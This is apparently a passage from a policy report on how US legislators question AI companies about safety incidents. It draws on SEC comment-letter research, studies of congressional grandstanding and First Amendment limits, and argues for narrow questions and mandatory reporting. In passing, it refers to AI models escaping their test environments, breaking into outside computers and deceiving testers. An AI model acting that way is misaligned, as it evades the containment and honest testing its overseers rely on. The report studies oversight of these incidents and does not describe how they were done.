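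### What a company has to lose

A reply to a legislator is a written statement that a plaintiff can quote in court. Suppose an AI company tells a senator that its models escaped from their test environments 12 times last year. Anyone harmed by a later escape can argue that the company knew about the danger and carried on. A company that expects lawsuits has a strong reason to describe its safeguards and leave out the number of escapes. A company that voluntarily hands over legal advice may also lose the right to keep that advice confidential in later lawsuits, which is one reason some companies prefer a subpoena to a voluntary request.

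Securities law makes companies more cautious, because investors can sue over misleading statements. A general assurance is harder to prove false than a specific figure. American courts are also less likely to find fault with a company's warnings to investors when the warnings are long and unspecific. A company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in autumn 2026, must also avoid statements outside its prospectus that could look like promotion.

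Companies also give vague answers to protect trade secrets. According to *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, companies with more to lose from informing competitors describe their risks less specifically. In AI, a detailed account of how a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it. It may also reveal a security flaw that attackers could exploit before it is fixed.

Trade secrets and security are legitimate reasons to withhold some details from the public, but they rarely justify withholding a count or a date. They do not explain, for instance, why OpenAI's 2026 reply about the Hugging Face break-in gave no total for earlier incidents. Fear of lawsuits may explain that omission better. A company is entitled to protect its legal position, but doing so protects its owners, not the public, so legislators have less reason to defer to that concern.

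A confidential briefing could meet the legitimate concerns if the company also had to answer in public. The company could publish its reply with the sensitive details removed, explain each cut, and show committee staff the full text. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a similar procedure for companies that answer its questions. Under the SEC's *Excerpt from Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline Quarterly Update* (2007), a company could request confidential treatment for material it submitted on paper, but its electronic correspondence could not be confidential.

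But companies may not trust Congress to keep their information secret. The Constitution protects members from legal action over what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that this protection covered him. A committee could reassure a company by agreeing in advance on who would see the material, or by letting staff read it on the company's premises without taking copies.

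### Why legislators ask questions that are easy to dodge

Legislators are partly to blame, because they can benefit from a hearing or a letter without learning anything. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied "grandstanding", which means using a hearing to send a political message. Park analysed about a million statements that members made at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016.

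To measure grandstanding, Park showed trained online workers pairs of paragraphs and asked which was more opinionated and which was more concerned with facts. The workers treated a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass the witness. Park used 30,000 of these comparisons, covering 3,000 paragraphs, to train statistical models that scored all the other statements. On 300 paragraphs not used in training, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' judgements.

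Members grandstanded more when they had less power to make law. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority when the president's opponents controlled the House, and about 1.3 points higher when the president's party controlled it. These effects are small, since a typical member's score varied by about 4.3 points over time. Chairs' statements scored about 4.4 points lower than other members' statements. Park's scores are relative, so they don't show what share of all questions were grandstanding.

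The conditions that encourage grandstanding were present in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and Democrats wrote many of the letters about AI safety. Park studied hearings, but legislators have the same reason to grandstand in letters, which they usually publish. Democrats will chair committees from January 2027, which should give them more reason to seek facts. The change may be modest, because Park's estimates suggest that majority members grandstand more when the other party holds the presidency, though the margin of error for that result includes zero.

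Voters appear to reward grandstanding. *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) compared members' grandstanding scores with their later election results. Members who grandstanded more than in the previous Congress tended to increase their vote share, according to Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). Few voters watch hearings, so members presumably spread their best moments through press releases and social media. A vague answer from a company can even help a legislator, who can then complain about it in another press release.

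Fire-alarm oversight probably makes this worse, because a hearing that follows an alarm will nearly always be about a problem. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how a policy is working. Their paper, *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, discusses a Senate hearing in January 2024 at which the chief executives of several technology companies testified about the exploitation of children on social media. A committee could hold a second hearing a few months later on whether the company's fixes had worked, but by then there would be less press coverage to attract its members.

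Some questions are weak because the people asking them know too little. A staff member who doesn't know that a company keeps logs of its agents' network traffic can't ask for them. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific subjects, and committees get much of their expertise from the witnesses they invite. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) counted 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, about ten per hearing, and found that some kinds of witness provided more analytical information than others. An outside expert can explain how AI agents escape from a test, but only the company knows how often its own agents have done so. Nobody appears to have measured whether committees with more technical staff get better answers from companies.

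### A regulator that keeps asking

The SEC's comment letters are an example of expert, persistent questioning. SEC staff review companies' annual reports and other filings, and write to a company when something looks incomplete or wrong. The company replies, and the staff can write again until they are satisfied. The law requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years, so the reviews are a form of police-patrol oversight. Deloitte, an accounting firm, found that reviews took about 48 days on average from 2019 to 2023 and about 77 per cent ended within 60 days (Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*).

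The SEC's comment letters often get results. Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) found that the SEC sent comments in more than half of its reviews in most years, and that companies' written disclosures became more transparent afterwards. *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017) found that the company immediately amended a filing in more than 17 per cent of the cases studied. An amendment is a good test of whether a company has done more than reply, because by making one the company accepts that the original needed changing.

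Questions about disclosure may also change conduct. Diepenbrock (2017) reports in *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds* that companies that received an SEC comment about tax were more likely to disclose more about their taxes and to pay more in cash to the tax authorities. This could partly reflect how the SEC chooses its targets. If staff tend to question companies whose tax bills are unusually low, some of those bills would have gone up anyway.

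An SEC letter to one company can influence what others disclose. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied companies that had received no letter about their "risk factors", the part of an annual report that lists what could go wrong. These companies made larger changes to their risk factors the next year if the SEC had questioned the industry's leader, a close rival or many others in the industry. They also measured how specific the risk factors were by what remained after removing wording that was general or common to the industry. After the SEC had questioned the industry's leader, the other companies included more information specific to themselves, and the SEC was then less likely to question them.

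If AI companies react in the same way, a letter to OpenAI could improve what Google or Anthropic publishes. A researcher who compared OpenAI with rivals that had received no letter would underestimate the letter's effect, because the rivals would have changed too. Such spillover is plausible because the AI industry has few leading companies and they watch one another closely. But companies that rewrote their risk factors expected the SEC to read them, whereas an AI company may not expect a busy senator to read its next safety report.

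Unlike a senator who writes a letter, the SEC can hold up a share offering until the company resolves the staff's comments on its registration documents, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process*. It can also refer suspected fraud to its enforcement division. The comment-letter studies are therefore evidence for persistent questioning backed by legal power, not for letters alone.

Even so, these powers seem to have achieved little without publicity. Since a change of policy in 2004, the SEC has published its letters and the companies' replies, now no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* reports that the letters had only a weak effect on companies' reporting before the SEC began publishing them, but appeared to be effective afterwards. *Does the SEC's Public Disclosure of its Oversight Actions Matter?*, which examines the same change,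 found that share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements during reviews when the letters were public. Shareholders and directors may have started paying attention to questions that only the SEC's staff had previously seen.

This is an argument against relying on confidential briefings, which remove the one advantage of a legislator's letter. The SEC's delay is a reasonable compromise because the company can correct its answers before the public reads them, but knows that the public will. *Understanding the SEC Comment Letter Process* (2023), by the law firm Perkins Coie, advises clients not to put anything in a reply that they would not want the world to know, and warns that incomplete answers can bring more questions and make the company look bad.

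A poor answer to the SEC therefore has consequences for the company. Cassell, Cunningham and Lisic (2019) found in *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* that harder-to-read replies were associated with longer reviews and more corrections to past accounts. Companies with something to hide may write less clearly, so the poor writing may not have caused the delay, but in either case the staff kept pursuing the matter.

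### Asking for something checkable

A legislator can make a vague answer easier to recognise by asking a narrower question. If asked "How do you prevent your models from escaping their test environments?", a company can answer truthfully by describing its policies without revealing whether they work. The table shows how to split this question into four narrower requests.

| What to ask for | Possible wording | What it prevents |
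|---|---|---|
| A definition | "Count as an escape any occasion on which a model connected to a computer outside its test environment without permission. If your own definition differs, please state it." | The company counting only the most serious cases |
| A count | "How many escapes did you record in 2026, and in how many test runs?" | A description of one incident in place of a total |
| A date | "When did the earliest of these begin, and when did a member of staff first notice it?" | A phrase such as "we acted quickly" |
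| A named document | "Please send the instructions in force on 1 July 2026 that told staff when to stop a test." | An account written to suit the question |

The definition of an escape matters most, because the other answers depend on it. One company could report 300 escapes and another three because the first counts every unauthorised connection and the second counts only those that did damage. The number of test runs also matters, because three escapes in 1,000 runs would be far more worrying than three in a million.

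A document is useful because its author didn't know that a legislator would read it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal requested such documents in October 2026, when they asked the Trump administration how technology companies had influenced its AI policy. They wanted a 31-item questionnaire that a White House office had reportedly sent to the industry, along with the companies' answers, according to Li Dan, writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The companies had already written the answers, so nobody could object that preparing them would take too long. But the officials who held the answers had political reasons to refuse, because the senators were accusing the officials of serving the companies' interests.

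Narrow questions can also let a company leave out related failures. If a legislator asks only about escapes from test environments, a company can answer fully without mentioning a model that deceived its testers. Ending with a broad question, such as whether the company knows of any similar failure the other questions did not cover, would make that omission riskier for the company.

The Levin Center, an institute at Wayne State University that trains legislators and their staff in oversight, recommends that both parties conduct inquiries together and establish the facts before arguing over what to do about them. Staff from both parties read the same documents and attend the same interviews. A company would then find it harder to dismiss their questions as partisan or to wait for control of Congress to change. But the approach is slow and its early stages produce few headlines, so members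 would have to give up the rewards that Park describes.

### When candour brings more questions

Even well-designed questions can discourage openness if legislators put them only to companies that have already admitted something. Suppose a company discovers an embarrassing incident that nobody outside knows about. If it discloses the incident now, it loses 10 (in millions of dollars, say) through bad publicity and legal fees. If it stays silent and someone exposes the incident later, it loses 40, because it also looks dishonest. With a probability p of exposure, the company should disclose if:

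10 < p × 40

The company will therefore disclose only if it puts the chance of exposure above 25 per cent. More generally, the threshold is the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from exposure. The table shows how outside pressure could change this threshold.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost of later exposure | Chance of exposure needed before the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
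| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Disclosure also brings hostile letters and hearings | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Concealment also brings a fine of 60 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Both | 20 | 100 | 20% |

Questioning can also raise the chance of exposure. In the first situation, a company that thought the chance was 20 per cent would stay silent. If it then learned that a committee was about to interview its former staff, it might raise its estimate to 35 per cent and disclose. So questioning encourages companies to be open when they have disclosed nothing, but hostile questioning discourages openness once they have disclosed something.

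In 2026, legislators directed most of their detailed questions at companies that had disclosed something. Anthropic is a better test than OpenAI of whether questioning discourages disclosure, because Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, while OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Legislators sent Anthropic a list of questions 11 days after it disclosed its incidents. A developer that had not searched its records would have had nothing to report and might have received no letter.

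Details can attract questions too. In 2024 Warren and Representative Lori Trahan based several of their follow-up questions on facts that Jason Kwon of OpenAI had given to other senators. The SEC does something similar. *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* (Li, Rogo and colleagues, 2023) examines how the agency uses companies' voluntary disclosures to check their mandatory ones. This is sensible and usually benefits the public, but companies' lawyers learn from it that every extra fact creates more work.

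Published promises can have the same effect. When Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in AI development in August 2026, he quoted statements OpenAI and Meta had made in 2025. He reminded OpenAI that it had said it would "halt further development" if its models reached a critical level of danger without strong safeguards. He could not have quoted such a promise if the company had never published one.

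None of this proves that legislators punished candour. The companies that disclosed incidents had serious ones to disclose, and those deserved questions however the public learned of them. Openness helped OpenAI in one respect, because Representative Greg Casar held up its fuller disclosures as a standard that Anthropic should meet. Frankness may also do less harm in other ways than executives fear. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that a colleague's similar warning could complicate the company's stock market listing. But *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported that investors did not seem worried.

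Legislators can reduce the penalty for candour by sending every developer the same questions. In March 2026, after a dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies about their work for the department. The senators asked about the rules for military use and each company's controls against misuse (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). Although Anthropic was the company in the news, its competitors also had to decide how to answer. Share prices do not move on average when the SEC publishes a comment letter, which also suggests that routine questions carry little stigma.

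### A senator asks for less alarm

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected to Anthropic being too frank about the dangers of AI. On 5 October 2026 he wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and accused him of an "alarmist approach" to AI, according to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026). Moreno said he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings in it while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Investors were then discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion for the company. Moreno wanted Amodei to say more about how AI could strengthen national security and defend against the threats Amodei described.

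Moreno built his case from frank statements by people at Anthropic. Stan reports that Moreno cited Coxon's resignation and quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Moreno also wrote that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and accused Amodei of an "instinct" to "wreak havoc" on public debate.

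Moreno raised a fair question about consistency, since investors need to know whether a company's public warnings match what it tells them in its prospectus. He could have asked Amodei for the evidence behind the 25 per cent estimate, or for Anthropic's internal assessments of the risk. The public would have learned more from either than from a change of tone. If Amodei had followed Moreno's advice, legislators would have known less about what the head of a leading AI company believed.

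Amodei was under pressure from both sides. Sanders wanted him to pause development, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's insiders had led to demands in Congress for urgent action. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that President Trump, by contrast, had attacked Amodei and other executives who called for regulation, and spoke of "a sick conspiracy". An executive who wanted to avoid this pressure would have said nothing about the risks.

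There is no sign that Moreno's letter silenced Anthropic. In November the company announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, even though this news was not reassuring.

### How far officials may press

Under the First Amendment, officials may criticise a company's speech and try to persuade it to say something else, but they may not threaten official punishment to suppress that speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that the head of New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Courts in such cases consider the official's power over the recipient, the wording and tone of the message, how the recipient understood it, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

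By these tests, Moreno's letter looks like lawful persuasion. He could not punish Anthropic on his own, and the passages Stan quotes contain no threat. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2023 about a letter in which Warren criticised Amazon for promoting a book that she said spread Covid-19 misinformation. The court noted that one senator could not penalise Amazon on her own.

Companies can ignore a senator's questions, and that lack of power therefore helps to make the senator's criticism lawful. A committee chair or a regulator has to be more careful about mixing demands for information with complaints about opinions. The executive branch has the most power to harm an AI company. Earlier in 2026, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office, the Trump administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company resisted unrestricted military use of its models. That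 dispute was over military use, but executives who remembered it might well take a president's complaint about their speech more seriously than a senator's.

Even unlawful pressure can be hard to challenge. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court threw out the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked the restrictions on their social media posts to official pressure. If an AI company became more guarded after a senator's letter, an outsider would have the same difficulty showing that the letter was the cause.

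Legislators can still ask for facts under these limits, such as the number of incidents in 2026, because that does not require a company to change its opinions. Asking a company to sound more optimistic or more worried comes closer to requiring that.

### Making disclosure compulsory

The simplest way to make companies more candid is to require disclosure. If every developer has to report the same incidents, a company that reports one does not look unusually frank or alarmist, and its executives can tell critics that the law required it. In the worked example, a fine of 60 for concealment also lowers the threshold from 25 to 10 per cent.

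A law that requires companies to disclose problems removes the competitive advantage of staying silent. If it also requires them to look for problems, a cautious company no longer has to worry that it will seem more dangerous than a rival that didn't check. An incident report can still embarrass a company and help people to sue it.

Experience with risk factors suggests that requiring companies to disclose risks does not by itself produce useful information. American companies must describe their main risks to investors, and many use standard phrases that could apply to any competitor. Even the SEC's expert reviewers are less likely to question standardised wording than specific wording. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* found that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and its results suggest that such reports also helped analysts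 judge a company's risks.

A law on AI incidents would therefore work better if it required counts, dates and definitions, and gave an official the job of questioning incomplete reports. It would also be easier to defend in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a Californian law that made social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it probably compelled them to speak on controversial matters. A company would find it harder to raise that objection to reporting how many times its models broke into someone else's computers, since that is a matter of fact.
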